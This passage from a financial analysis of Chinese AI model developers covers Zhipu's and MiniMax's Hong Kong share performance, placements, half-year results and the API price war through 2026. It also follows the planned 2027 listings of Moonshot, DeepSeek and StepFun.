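The plan allowed for between 9.1 million and 38.8 million new shares, or 2% to 8% of the company's shares after the issue. The number Zhipu needs to issue depends on the share price. If mainland investors paid the Hong Kong price, Zhipu would have needed to issue about 10 million shares at the 17 June close of HK$1,660, or about 24 million at the 14 September price of HK$721.

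MiniMax signed its agreement with CITIC Securities on 29 May. Caixin's *MiniMax Eyes Shanghai Listing as China AI Firms Chase Capital* (2026) linked the plan to rising computing costs and the hope of a higher valuation on the mainland. MiniMax was more cautious, saying it was still evaluating a STAR Market listing and had hired advisers to help it meet the requirements.

These were still the latest known steps in early December 2026, and it is unclear how far either company had progressed since. The planned listings added no shares to the market in July or August, but investors had known since early June that more shares might come.

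### The August fall

On 18 August Zhipu's shares were down 16.6% by midday, after touching HK$1,000, and MiniMax's were down 12.2% at HK$293. 吕 linked Zhipu's fall to GLM-5.3, which Zhipu had released four days earlier. Investors had hoped for a larger flagship, but GLM-5.3 had the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) as GLM-5.2, 753 billion, and all of its improvement came from further training. Goldman Sachs called the model another major leap for Chinese AI but kept its neutral rating on the shares.

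Zhipu disagreed that a bigger model would have been better. It said it had kept the size constant and spent a month scaling up the later stages of training, and that the new model completed over 50% more tasks than GLM-5.2 in a coding evaluation. This is evidence of technical progress, though Zhipu designed the test, and it does not show whether customers would pay more for the new model.

Price was the other worry. Zhipu had kept GLM-5.2's price for its new model for the time being, and that price was still 2.2 times higher than DeepSeek's new off-peak price for V4 Pro, according to 吕. American companies were also charging less. OpenAI had cut the API price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80%, and Google was temporarily offering Gemini 3.7 Flash at half price. Zhipu's repeated price increases had helped lift its shares in the spring, so any sign that the increases were over would matter to investors.

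Some of the pricing news was good for Zhipu. DeepSeek had raised V4 Pro's peak-hour output price from 6 yuan to 27 yuan per million tokens, which gave its Chinese competitors room to charge more. In July, Goldman Sachs had taken DeepSeek's planned increase as a sign that the price war was easing.

MiniMax had no comparable product news that day. 吕 mentioned doubts about whether its ARR could keep growing and about a strategy that had wavered between consumer apps, video and coding. Some investors were also unwilling to buy more Zhipu shares just before its half-year results. New models were arriving almost every week, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. 吕 also blamed the growing choice of AI shares, as Moonshot and StepFun prepared to list.

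Zhipu soon offered GLM-5.3-Flash, which cost a tenth as much as GLM-5.2 and, by Zhipu's account, outperformed it. The company had first released the model anonymously as Ox-Alpha, and within a week developers were using it more than any other model on OpenRouter. Zhipu's shares surged on 27 August after the company revealed that the model was its own, Yicai Global reported.

### The half-year results

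Both companies reported fast growth but lower margins than in late 2025. The table's figures for the second half of 2025 are the full-year figures minus those for the first half.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | 953.9 million yuan (about $142 million) | $116.6 million |
| Growth on first half of 2025 | 399.7% | 283.1% |
| Growth on second half of 2025 | about 79% | about 140% |
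| Gross margin, first half of 2026 | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Gross margin, second half of 2025 | about 38% | about 34% |
| Adjusted net loss | 1.96 billion yuan (about $292 million) | $293.0 million |
| Net loss | 2.07 billion yuan (about $308 million) | $358.0 million |

Compared with the previous six months, MiniMax's revenue grew faster than Zhipu's, but Zhipu's total includes its shrinking installation business. Zhipu's cloud revenue was about five times what it was in the second half of 2025.

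Zhipu's margin fell because of the shift to lower-margin cloud services. The cloud margin rose from 18.9% in 2025 to 24.6%, and Zhipu said its average API price had roughly doubled since the start of the year. MiniMax presented its margin as an improvement on the 12.1% it reported for the first half of 2025, but the margin had almost halved since the second half of that year. The M3 price cut came in June, too late to explain much of that decline.

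Zhipu's accounts also help explain the July placement. At the end of June it had 3.99 billion yuan in cash, enough to cover about a year of losses at the first-half rate, and owed banks 2.22 billion yuan. Without new money, it would soon have had to slow its spending.

After the results, Zhipu's shares were up 2.9% at HK$1,230 by midday on 1 September, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026). That price was 59% below the June high but still valued the company at about 260 times its annualised first-half revenue. By 11 September the shares had fallen by more than a third, to about HK$793. Zhipu announced its second placement two days later, so the placement can explain that fall only if investors expected it.

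## The rivals expected to list in 2027

On 2 September, eleven days before Zhipu announced its second placement, the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that Moonshot AI had applied to list in Hong Kong. Moonshot was one of three private Chinese model developers that journalists linked with an IPO during 2026. The other two were DeepSeek of Hangzhou, which planned to list in Shanghai, and StepFun of Shanghai, which was preparing to list in Hong Kong.

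Few other candidates remained. Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun were four of the six start-ups that Chinese commentators called the AI "little tigers". The other two, Baichuan and 01.AI, had stopped competing in general-purpose models, according to *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (郭, 2026). DeepSeek was not one of the six.

Journalists got nearly all the reported dates and valuations from unnamed people. The companies themselves said very little.

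### Moonshot AI

Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua professor who had also worked at Meta and Google, co-founded Moonshot in Beijing in early 2023. The company makes the Kimi models and sells chatbot subscriptions to individuals and model access to businesses. Its investors include Alibaba, Tencent and the venture firms IDG Capital and HSG. In May 2026 it raised more than $2 billion from backers including the delivery company Meituan and the phone operator China Mobile, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

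In early June, 郭 put Moonshot's cash at more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) and expected no IPO in the short term. Moonshot also had to change its corporate structure before listing. It was a "red-chip" company, in which a holding company registered abroad controls the Chinese business and investors own shares in the holding company. Osawa reported that after Chinese regulators introduced new rules, Moonshot had to unwind this arrangement and make a mainland company the parent.

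In July, Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) reported that Moonshot had sent its investors a resolution to approve a Hong Kong listing. The IPO could follow within six months, by about mid-January 2027. Moonshot had already talked to the banks CICC and Goldman Sachs about working on it, and was completing a funding round that might value the company at more than $30 billion.

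Days earlier Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Moonshot said that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were more capable overall. Bloomberg's sources said the company had been preparing for the IPO before K3's release, and they attributed the IPO plans to its sales. Moonshot's ARR had grown from $200 million in April to $300 million in June.

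A shareholder resolution shows that managers are serious enough to ask their backers for consent, but it does not commit the company to a date. The September application was a bigger step. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) identified it as an A1 application, the form that starts the Hong Kong exchange's review. The filing was confidential, and the company did not respond to reporters.

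Moonshot hoped to raise $3 billion and had added Deutsche Bank to its advisers, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). The funding round now valued it at $50 billion, at least $10 billion more than investors would have expected from the figures reported in July. That was about 167 times its June ARR, although the multiple on September's sales was probably lower. Demand for K3 had strained Moonshot's computing capacity. It was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host the model in return for a share of the revenue. A deal would let Moonshot serve more customers without finding all the chips itself.

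American politics could interfere with those deals. US officials had been examining allegations that Moonshot had misused other companies' technology, which might also deter some American funds from buying its shares when it lists.

At the start of September, investors still valued Zhipu more highly than Moonshot, at about $66 billion. Zhipu had lost that lead by 14 September, when its share price fell to HK$721 and its roughly 466 million shares were worth about $43 billion. The comparison is imperfect because a private company negotiates its valuation with a few investors, and the figure stays fixed until the next negotiation. If Moonshot's shares had traded every day, they might have fallen that month too.

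*Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 10 September that Moonshot was also considering a second listing in Shanghai. The reasons were its need for cash, the long queue to list in Hong Kong, and possibly the falling share prices of MiniMax and Zhipu. Companies, led by Chinese technology businesses, had raised $41.2 billion in Hong Kong by mid-August, and more large offerings were coming. A Shanghai listing would give Moonshot access to different investors but require a second set of approvals.

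In early October, Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO after $50 billion valuation* (2026) and Kitson both reported that Moonshot now expected to list in the first quarter of 2027. Kitson added that the company might begin talks with investors that month to gauge their interest. Banks use such talks to find out what price large funds would accept before they commit to an offer. The end of the quarter is about ten weeks later than the earliest timetable reported in July, so the listing had either slipped a little or become less certain.

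The sum had also grown, from $3 billion to as much as $5 billion, nearly as much as the $5.5 billion or more that Moonshot had raised since its founding. Little else in the October reports was new. Investors had known since July that Moonshot wanted to list in Hong Kong within about half a year, and had seen reports in early September that it had applied.

In mid-November, Moonshot still planned to go public, according to *Chinas KI-Offensive* (2026), an article on a German financial news site. MiniMax and Zhipu shares had already fallen in October, so the weak market had not made Moonshot abandon its IPO.

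### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, led by Liang Wenfeng, is better known abroad than Moonshot because one of its models alarmed Silicon Valley in 2025. It took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised $7.4 billion at a valuation of more than $50 billion. Tencent and the battery maker CATL were among the investors. DeepSeek needed the round partly to keep its researchers, whom rivals were trying to hire, according to China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China’s AI IPO Rush* (2026). Share options are easier to use to retain staff once outside investors have valued the company.

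The terms were unusually strict for commercial investors, who received no voting rights and agreed not to sell for five years. The state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund received voting rights and had no lock-up.

If the five years run from June 2026 and the restriction still applies after a listing, the commercial investors could not sell until mid-2031. DeepSeek's shareholders would then be less exposed to the kind of selling MiniMax saw when its early investors became free to sell after six months. But few DeepSeek shares might be available at first, and the price could swing as widely as Zhipu's did in the spring.

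On 14 July, a month after DeepSeek's first funding round, Now Finance's *DeepSeek據報已籌備A股IPO 最快今年申請上市* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company had started preparing for a mainland listing and was talking to accountants and investment banks. DeepSeek reportedly intended to apply in 2026 and begin trading in 2027. The unnamed sources warned that the timing could change and that success would depend on the market and the company's performance.

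DeepSeek wanted to finish its accounts by the end of December and would apply to list in late 2026 or early 2027, depending on when they were ready, according to DoNews' *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026). China Money Network reported that the company would list on the STAR Market in the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest.

A second-quarter listing would be fast for DeepSeek, which was still choosing advisers in July. Zhipu's preparations for its own Shanghai IPO had reached the regulator's acceptance check by 17 June, yet in early December the IPO still had no known date. If DeepSeek took as long, it would miss the second quarter.

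One obstacle had become smaller. On 17 June the Shanghai exchange published a guideline, known as No. 10, on how AI model developers could use the STAR Market's fifth set of listing standards. These standards do not require a profit or even large revenue. They suit a company like DeepSeek, whose managers had told prospective investors that it would keep concentrating on frontier research. An applicant must instead meet conditions that DoNews summarised as follows:

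- Its main business is developing large AI models itself, or providing services or applications based on them.
- It has made advances in core technology that give it a clear advantage, or it leads important national AI projects.
- It has released at least one large model that people use on a large scale.
- It discloses its user numbers, how much customers use its models, its download rankings and examples of use in real businesses.
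- Its models appear in the rankings of leading evaluations, and it can keep improving them.

DoNews said the guideline could have been written for DeepSeek. The disclosure requirement also matters to Zhipu and MiniMax shareholders because it would give them detailed figures on a competitor that sells its models for much less.

DeepSeek continued to raise money privately. In July it sought at least 10 billion yuan at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan (about $71 billion) before the new investment. It planned to spend the money on its own data centres and more AI chips, and was reportedly designing a chip to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. DoNews suspected that DeepSeek also wanted more state funds. By early September its reported valuation was around $74 billion.

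In October, DeepSeek's fundraising target rose to 80–100 billion yuan (roughly $12–15 billion), with Tencent and CATL leading the round. If July's valuation still held, the company would be worth $83–86 billion after the investment. Euronews reported that the round was encouraging bets on an IPO.

The October news was therefore about private funding, and the main evidence for a listing was still what unnamed people had said in July. A successful round could make an IPO less urgent. It would bring DeepSeek at least twice as much as Moonshot hoped to raise from the public, without quarterly scrutiny of a business that had put research ahead of sales. But DeepSeek's investors and employees would still want a way to sell their shares eventually, and a high private valuation gives them a reason to hope for a good price.

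Listing in Shanghai affects who can buy the shares. Mainland exchanges have plenty of domestic money but attract fewer foreign funds than Hong Kong. Chinese companies in strategic industries often list on the mainland first, as the robot maker Unitree and the chip designer Moore Threads did. An international fund that holds Zhipu might find DeepSeek harder to buy than Moonshot. Mainland investors who buy Zhipu through Stock Connect could buy DeepSeek on their home market.

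### StepFun

StepFun is smaller and was the first of the three to come close to a listing. Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft vice-president, founded it in 2023. It builds models into phones, cars and other devices, and its partners include the phone makers Oppo, Honor and ZTE. StepFun says its models run on more than 42 million devices. It had revenue of almost 500 million yuan (about $74 million) in 2025 and expected about 1.2 billion yuan in 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026).

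StepFun raised more than 5 billion yuan in January and nearly $2.5 billion in May. The second round included ZTE and several companies that make phones or their parts. Tencent invested again, and the government-owned Hong Kong Investment Corporation joined. This was the corporation's first direct investment in a developer of general-purpose models, according to 鉅亨網's *#階躍星辰 新聞* (2026), and it looked like official support for a Hong Kong listing.

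The company also changed its corporate structure before Moonshot did. In April it unwound its red-chip arrangement and became a joint-stock company so that the mainland business could sell shares in Hong Kong directly.

On 8 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that StepFun might apply to the Hong Kong exchange as early as that day. Its main investors had proposed a valuation of up to $12 billion, though that could still change. 郭 put the valuation offered to cornerstone investors at about $10 billion.

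Even the higher figure was well below MiniMax's market value at the time, which was nearly HK$150 billion, or about $19 billion. The two companies had similar revenue in 2025, so a StepFun IPO could have made MiniMax look expensive. MiniMax's faster growth might justify some of the difference. Its first-half revenue was 3.8 times that of a year earlier, while StepFun expected its 2026 revenue to be 2.4 times the previous year's.

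StepFun also competed less directly with the listed companies than Moonshot did. A phone maker that has built a model into its devices is harder for a rival to win over than a developer who uses an API. In July StepFun moved further into hardware with its own phone, the STEPX Neo, and an operating system for AI agents.

It is unclear whether StepFun ever submitted its application. The June reports said only that it intended to, and a confidential filing would not have been public. In December, Reuters reported that StepFun had restructured to prepare for a Hong Kong listing, but it mentioned a confidential filing only for Infinigence, a computing supplier.

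On 24 November, China's anti-corruption watchdog announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the Communist Party chief of Shanghai, who had made AI central to the city's economic strategy. StepFun and Infinigence suspended their listings shortly afterwards, according to a Reuters report based on two unnamed people and relayed in *Chinese AI Firms Halt Hong Kong IPO Plans* (Faisal, 2026). Both companies had received support from the city investment company Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment.

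The securities regulator was reviewing technology investments linked to Chen, including those of the $2.2 billion Shanghai Future Industries Fund. Reuters had not established that either company did anything wrong. Some of its sources expected delays to ease once Shanghai had a new party chief, which could allow StepFun to return to its plan. No new date was known in early December.

### Other companies in the October reports

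Bloomberg reported in October that Infinigence had applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong and was aiming for the first half of 2027. Reuters later could not verify this. Infinigence supplies computing power to AI companies and does not develop models, so Zhipu and MiniMax could be its customers, and its shares would be a poor substitute for theirs. Funds might still sell some Zhipu or MiniMax shares to make room for it.

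When MiniMax and Zhipu shares fell in October, Moonshot was the only rival model developer with both a reported application and a target listing date in early 2027. DeepSeek had a target date but was not yet due to apply. StepFun had been expected to apply in June, but no application had been confirmed by October.

### What could delay the listings

Moonshot needed clearance from the China Securities Regulatory Commission as well as the authorities in Hong Kong. The commission's decision is especially important for companies in strategic industries such as AI. If the commission took longer than expected, Moonshot could fail to list in the first quarter even if it satisfied the Hong Kong exchange.

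DeepSeek would still have to go through the commission if it chose Shanghai, and it would need to complete the same preparation and acceptance check as Zhipu before it could apply. The new guideline makes it easier for unprofitable developers to qualify, but reviewers still have to decide whether a developer's technology is as advanced as the company claims.

The regulators were already taking longer over technology listings before the Shanghai investigation, which analysts expected to worsen the slowdown, according to Faisal. China had also tightened its restrictions on foreign listings by companies with offshore structures. StepFun and Moonshot had worked to remove that problem, but StepFun's suspension shows that a restructured company with plenty of money and well-known investors can still be held up by events outside its business.

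Political risk varied by company. Reuters named only StepFun and Infinigence as having suspended their plans, and some Shanghai technology companies were unaffected. Moonshot and DeepSeek are based in other cities, but a general slowdown at the commission could still affect them both.

Government policy also gave developers a reason to go public. In April, Chinese regulators were advising several private technology companies not to accept American investment without explicit approval, according to 鉅亨網's summary of a Bloomberg report. This made it harder to raise private money from abroad. A Hong Kong IPO offers another way to reach foreign investors.

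Even after every regulator has agreed to a listing, the company may decide that the market is too weak. Hemay Pharmaceutical had finished taking orders for an IPO of up to HK$1.04 billion, with four large mainland fund managers as cornerstone investors, and was due to start trading in Hong Kong on 9 November. It postponed the listing, citing market conditions, and returned investors' money. It was one of several companies to halt a listing at a late stage that autumn, according to 钛媒体's *港股IPO大撤单*.

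If Moonshot sought the full $5 billion, its offering would be about 37 times the size of Hemay's. In a weak market, it could cut the price, sell fewer shares or wait. Its recent private funding allows it to wait, but doing so would hurt because it is short of computing power. The table shows the state of each plan in early December 2026.

| Company | Exchange | Expected date | Latest reported valuation | State of the plan |
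|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Hong Kong, possibly Shanghai as well | First quarter of 2027 | About $50 billion (October) | Fairly firm: reported confidential application, approvals still needed |
| DeepSeek | Shanghai (STAR Market) | Second quarter of 2027 at the earliest | About $74 billion (September) | Tentative: preparing accounts, application planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |
| StepFun | Hong Kong | None | Up to $12 billion (June) | Suspended in late November, application never confirmed |

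## October 2026: the fall in the shares and the reasons given

By 21 October, Zhipu's shares had fallen to about HK$496, 31% below their price on 14 September, the day after the company announced its second placement. MiniMax's had fallen to about HK$172, 41% below their price at midday on 18 August. Both companies' shares fell again on 22 October, when MiniMax closed below its IPO price for the first time.

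### The fall by date

Technology shares were falling around the world that month, according to 财新网's *MiniMax港股破发 市场为何重估AI模型公司？* (2026). 财新网's earlier coverage shows the decline had begun by 9 October, when the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT lost 7.79%, and was continuing on 15 October. 证券时报 reported that in Hong Kong the Hang Seng Tech Index fell along with the broader Hang Seng Index, and that investors became less willing to take risks.

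On Monday 19 October MiniMax released M3.1 Flash, its first new text model since M3 on 1 June. The company promoted it largely on price, saying that agent tasks cost 70% less than with the previous generation. 凤凰网 reported that the model failed to win over investors and made the selling worse.

On Thursday 22 October, MiniMax fell as low as HK$158.10 and closed at HK$160.70, down 6.52%. Zhipu fell as low as HK$447 and closed at HK$460.80, down 7.1%. Zhipu's shares had climbed much further than MiniMax's before falling, so investors who received them in the IPO still had almost four times their money. Investors who bought MiniMax at its first-day close of HK$345 had lost more than half their money. Eastmoney, 凤凰网 and 证券时报 discussed the day's falls without mentioning the rivals' expected listings.

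| Hong Kong dollars | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| IPO price | 116.20 | 165 |
| Record high | 2,980 (22 June) | 1,330 (18 March) |
| Close, 17 July | 1,107 | 216 |
| Close, 21 October (calculated) | about 496 | about 172 |
| Close, 22 October | 460.80 | 160.70 |
| Change from record high | −85% | −88% |
| Change from IPO price | +297% | −2.6% |

Both shares fell sharply again around 26 October, when Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to IT-Times. The new model has 3 trillion parameters, slightly more than the 2.8 trillion of July's Kimi K3. The shares had also fallen on 17 July, Zhipu by 28.49% and MiniMax by 15.62%. TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026) linked those falls to news about Moonshot. Zhipu lost about HK$205 billion in market value that day, nearly as much as the company was worth on 22 October.

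### How much value the two companies lost

In early July, the Chinese reporters 吕 and 刘 (2026) calculated in *大模型“双雄”较巅峰期合计蒸发9000亿，解禁后迎来商业化大考* that the companies had lost a combined HK$900 billion or so in market value between their intraday peaks and just before the lock-ups ended. The figures below are calculated the same way for later dates, at HK$7.8 to the US dollar.

| Date | Zhipu, HK$ billion | MiniMax, HK$ billion | Combined loss from the highs |
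|---|---|---|---|
| Record highs | 1,330 | 410 | |
| 7 July | 718 | about 101 | about $118 billion |
| 17 July | 515 | 75 | about $147 billion |
| 22 October | 225 | 57 | about $187 billion |

The combined loss in October falls to about $154 billion if Zhipu's value is measured from its close on 22 June, which 每日经济新闻 put at HK$1.07 trillion, rather than from that day's high. The lower figure is fairer because the high lasted only briefly.

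The change in share count has a smaller effect. The October values include about HK$25 billion of shares that the companies issued after their share prices peaked, so the shares that already existed had lost about $190 billion from their peak value.

Nearly four-fifths of the $187 billion had been lost by 17 July, almost seven weeks before LatePost reported that Moonshot had applied to list. The percentage losses in the autumn were still severe. Zhipu's share price fell 58% between 17 July and 22 October, but from a much lower level.

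### The price war

Eastmoney attributed the fall to the price war among model developers as well as the weak Hong Kong market. The price war had seemed to be easing in the summer, after DeepSeek raised its peak-hour prices. Then on 26 August Zhipu released its cheap GLM-5.3-Flash at half price for a limited time. DeepSeek cut its prices again when it launched V4.1 Flash on 10 September, according to 钛媒体.

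American developers were cutting prices too. 吕 noted that by mid-August Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Claude Fable 5. On 23 September OpenAI introduced its GPT-6 models and permanently halved its API prices. M3.1 Flash followed in October.

| Yuan per million tokens | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3, after the June cut | about 2.00 | about 8.00 |
| Zhipu GLM-5.3-Flash, full price | 1.60 | 5.60 |
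| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Zhipu GLM-5.3-Flash, launch offer | 0.80 | 2.80 |

M3.1 Flash costs half as much per token as M3, so the 70% saving that MiniMax advertised must also depend on something else, such as finishing a task with fewer tokens. Its low price was no longer unusual. OpenAI charged $0.10 (about 0.67 yuan) per million input tokens for Luna, the cheap version of GPT-6. That was less than MiniMax or Zhipu charged, even with Zhipu's launch offer. MiniMax was the most exposed to this competition because it earned most of its 2025 revenue abroad, where customers can freely choose American models.

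Zhipu also had to compete with other companies selling its model. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* summarised a study by the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracked GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter. Zhipu had published the weights at launch, and within a day twelve competitors were selling access to the model. By 15 September there were 26, and eight of them charged less than Zhipu.

In 20 days, Zhipu's share of the tokens that developers bought for this model on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%. Zhipu's daily volume dropped by 70%, even though total use of the model grew by 17%. Its share price had surged on 27 August on news that developers were using the model heavily, but less than three weeks later other companies were earning the money from most of that use. OpenRouter makes switching between providers especially easy, so Zhipu probably lost a smaller proportion of the customers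 who buy from it directly.

Moonshot tried to avoid this problem with Kimi K3. It published the weights on 27 July under a licence requiring companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year to sign a commercial agreement with it. In its talks with the American cloud companies, Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of what they earned from hosting K3. Such a licence may be hard to enforce, because the law is unclear on who owns the copyright in model weights.

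DeepSeek could afford low prices better than Zhipu or MiniMax. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek kept 70% to 80% of its API revenue from the V4 models after the cost of serving customers, partly because it ran them efficiently. Zhipu's cloud business kept 24.6%. If its October funding round succeeded, DeepSeek could also keep prices low for longer than either company could comfortably match.

### Revenue and gross margins

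In September, Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright of the research firm Rhodium Group published the most detailed comparison with American developers, *Examining China's AI Financing*. They estimated that China's AI build-out was 15–20% of the size of America's, and expected Chinese capital spending on AI to double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) and to pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027.

Rhodium put the combined ARR of seven Chinese developers at $10.7 billion between March and August, about a tenth of the total for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 鞭牛士's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). ByteDance accounted for about $4 billion and Alibaba for $2.4 billion. The other five were Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, DeepSeek and the video company Kuaishou.

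Rhodium estimated gross margins of about 65% at Anthropic and 45% at DeepSeek. Its figures for Zhipu and MiniMax, 26% and 18%, match their half-year accounts. At these margins, Zhipu needs two and a half times Anthropic's sales to have as much left for research and profit, and MiniMax needs more than three and a half times. Rhodium found that investors nevertheless valued Zhipu at 46 times its ARR, compared with 21 times for Anthropic and 34 times for OpenAI. Moonshot and DeepSeek had even higher multiples, at 50 and 163.

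Growth was the main argument for Zhipu's high multiple. Its ARR rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. MiniMax's ARR roughly quadrupled over the same period to $800 million, according to Caixin.

Rhodium's multiple for Zhipu fits the share price at the start of September. By 22 October, the same ARR implied multiples of only about 18 for Zhipu and 9 for MiniMax, so both had become cheaper than Anthropic on this measure. Wang Daiming used revenue over the 12 months to June in 虎嗅's *MiniMax破发，中国AI追赶美国最难的一关出现了* (2026) and found that Zhipu was more expensive than Anthropic. Zhipu was worth 129 times that revenue and MiniMax 44 times. Anthropic's multiple was 76, at the $1.5 trillion valuation that some investors were discussing for its IPO.

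The two methods give such different results because Zhipu's August ARR was about seven times its revenue over those 12 months. An investor who expected the summer's sales to last could call the shares cheap, while one who expected price cuts or rival hosts to reduce them would give more weight to the older revenue. Sales had held up so far, with Epoch AI putting Zhipu's annualised revenue at about $1.8 billion in September.

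MiniMax's margin is harder to explain. In the first nine months of 2025, the company earned a gross margin of 69.4% on its platform and enterprise services and only 4.7% on its consumer apps, according to 张. Moving toward enterprise customers should have raised the overall margin, but it fell from 29.7% in the last quarter of 2025 to 17.9% in the first half of 2026. Unless the apps were selling at a loss, the enterprise margin was at most about 28%.

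Wang Daiming blamed the price war for much of this decline, although the M3 price cut came late. MiniMax's older coding subscription may also have contributed. It charged by the number of requests, so MiniMax earned no more when an agent used a very large number of tokens on a single request. In June the company began charging for actual use, but customers complained that this was a price rise, and it halved the API price partly to calm them.

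Wang Daiming saw the customer base as the deeper problem. American developers sell to many software and financial companies, which care less about the price of AI because it saves them a lot of money by writing code. Chinese developers sell more to manufacturers and wholesalers, where AI helps with weekly reports and data entry but does little for the main business. Chinese software companies are also poor customers because their profits are small. The listed ones earned 690 million yuan on revenue of 298.8 billion yuan in the first half of 2024.

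These profit figures are two years old, as Wang Daiming acknowledged. The argument also fits Zhipu better than MiniMax, whose customers are mostly outside China. But it helps explain why prices stay low within China, where most businesses can use only domestic models and developers are largely protected from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The wait for a stronger MiniMax model

Investors also doubted whether MiniMax could still build a leading model. On the day the shares fell below their IPO price, 财新网 wrote that the company had not released a highly capable model for a long time. JPMorgan had made the same criticism on 15 June, when it lowered its rating on the shares from overweight (expected to do better than others) to neutral. The bank said MiniMax had not produced a model that led the Chinese field since M2, the predecessor of M2.5 and M3.

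JPMorgan thought this mattered more than before because developers were increasingly earning money from the same few products, namely APIs, coding and agents. Customers pay more for a stronger model, so a company with many users but a weaker model has less pricing power. MiniMax's wide range of video, voice and companion apps was therefore worth less to investors than in January.

Test results supported the bank's view. In early July, according to 吕 and 刘, Artificial Analysis ranked M3 ninth for general ability and Zhipu's main model fifth. M3 scored the same as one DeepSeek model but ranked below two DeepSeek models on value for money. M3.1 Flash made MiniMax more competitive on price, but a cheap, fast model could not show that the company had caught up with the leaders.

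This criticism does not apply to Zhipu, which had released GLM-5.2 in June and two more models in August. Despite these releases, Zhipu's shares fell 71% between 7 July and 22 October. MiniMax's shares, which the lack of a strong new model may have hurt, fell 56% from their price just before the lock-up ended.

### The slump in technology shares

Chinese AI shares had been falling since the summer. The Star50, an index of large companies on the STAR Market, had lost 40% in less than four months, or about $480 billion in market value, according to a Reuters report of 27 October carried by AsiaOne (*In China, the AI bubble has already burst*, 2026). China's main index of large companies was about 20% below its June high. The American Nasdaq was only 6% below a record it had set three weeks earlier.

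Reuters found no obvious trigger for the fall. Traders mentioned high share prices, tax bills and the risk that the United States or other countries would ban Chinese equipment from their data centres. A ban would hurt makers of chips and optical parts far more than Zhipu or MiniMax, which sell access to software. But high share prices were a problem for all of them. Even after its fall, the Star50 traded at around 100 times its companies' yearly earnings, compared with 30 times for the Nasdaq 100.

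Shares in other newly listed technology companies also fell. The robot maker Unitree had lost half its value since it began trading in August, and shares in the chip designers Moore Threads and MetaX had halved since July. In Hong Kong, Manycore, a maker of spatial design software that listed in April, fell more than 50% in October. Its lock-up expired on 19 October, freeing 92.64% of its shares for sale. The next day its managers promised to hold their shares for another 12 months, but the price kept falling, 证券时报 reported.

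MiniMax faced the same problem on a smaller scale. Huxiu had noted in June that a second MiniMax lock-up would end in October and release about 58 million shares, raising the tradable portion of the company from 46% to 65%. On 22 October, Eastmoney listed lock-up expiries among the pressures on the shares. Zhipu's next large expiry was not until 8 January 2027. Mainland investors had been able to buy MiniMax through Stock Connect since 6 August, when its shares rose as much as 22.77%, but in October they were not buying enough to stop the fall.

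Investors had also become less sure that AI developers would grow as fast as hoped. In mid-September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in model capability. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea and ruled out an IPO in 2026. 吕 argued that this weakened the main case for high valuations, which assumed that models would keep improving quickly. MiniMax's shares fell more than 6% on the next trading day, even though the company had no new share sale and OpenAI's decision removed a large competitor for investors' money.

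By late October some investors had cut the valuation they expected for Anthropic's IPO from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Hong Hao of Lotus Asset Management told Reuters that the slump in China would stop many companies from listing. If Moonshot were among them, the weak market that hurt its rivals Zhipu and MiniMax would also delay its IPO.

### Analysts who remained favourable

In July, before most of the autumn's price cuts, several analysts had recommended the two shares or seen good prospects for the companies. JPMorgan raised its target price for Zhipu from HK$1,800 to HK$2,000 and kept its overweight rating. It believed that publishing the weights of GLM-5.2 would spread the model through cloud companies and customers' own servers, and that some of these users would eventually pay Zhipu. The bank said the share price did not yet fully reflect this possibility.

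Epoch AI's findings on GLM-5.3-Flash count against that argument, because users moved to other hosts as the model spread. But JPMorgan was right to expect fast growth. Zhipu had told investors to expect an ARR of $1 billion by the end of 2026 and had passed that level by August. MiniMax was close to the $1 billion goal that Goldman Sachs had cited. Sales grew roughly as the two banks had hoped, but investors became willing to pay much less for each dollar of sales.

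By late October, the favourable views that Reuters reported were about Chinese shares in general. William Bratton of BNP Paribas saw opportunities for careful buyers. Goldman Sachs recommended dozens of Chinese AI shares in a new list, including CXMT and the optical-parts maker Innolight. HSBC found that Asian funds still held a higher proportion of Chinese shares than their benchmarks, although they had been selling for three months. The fund manager Wang Zhuo disagreed and expected Chinese chipmakers and AI suppliers to end up in a price war like other manufacturers.

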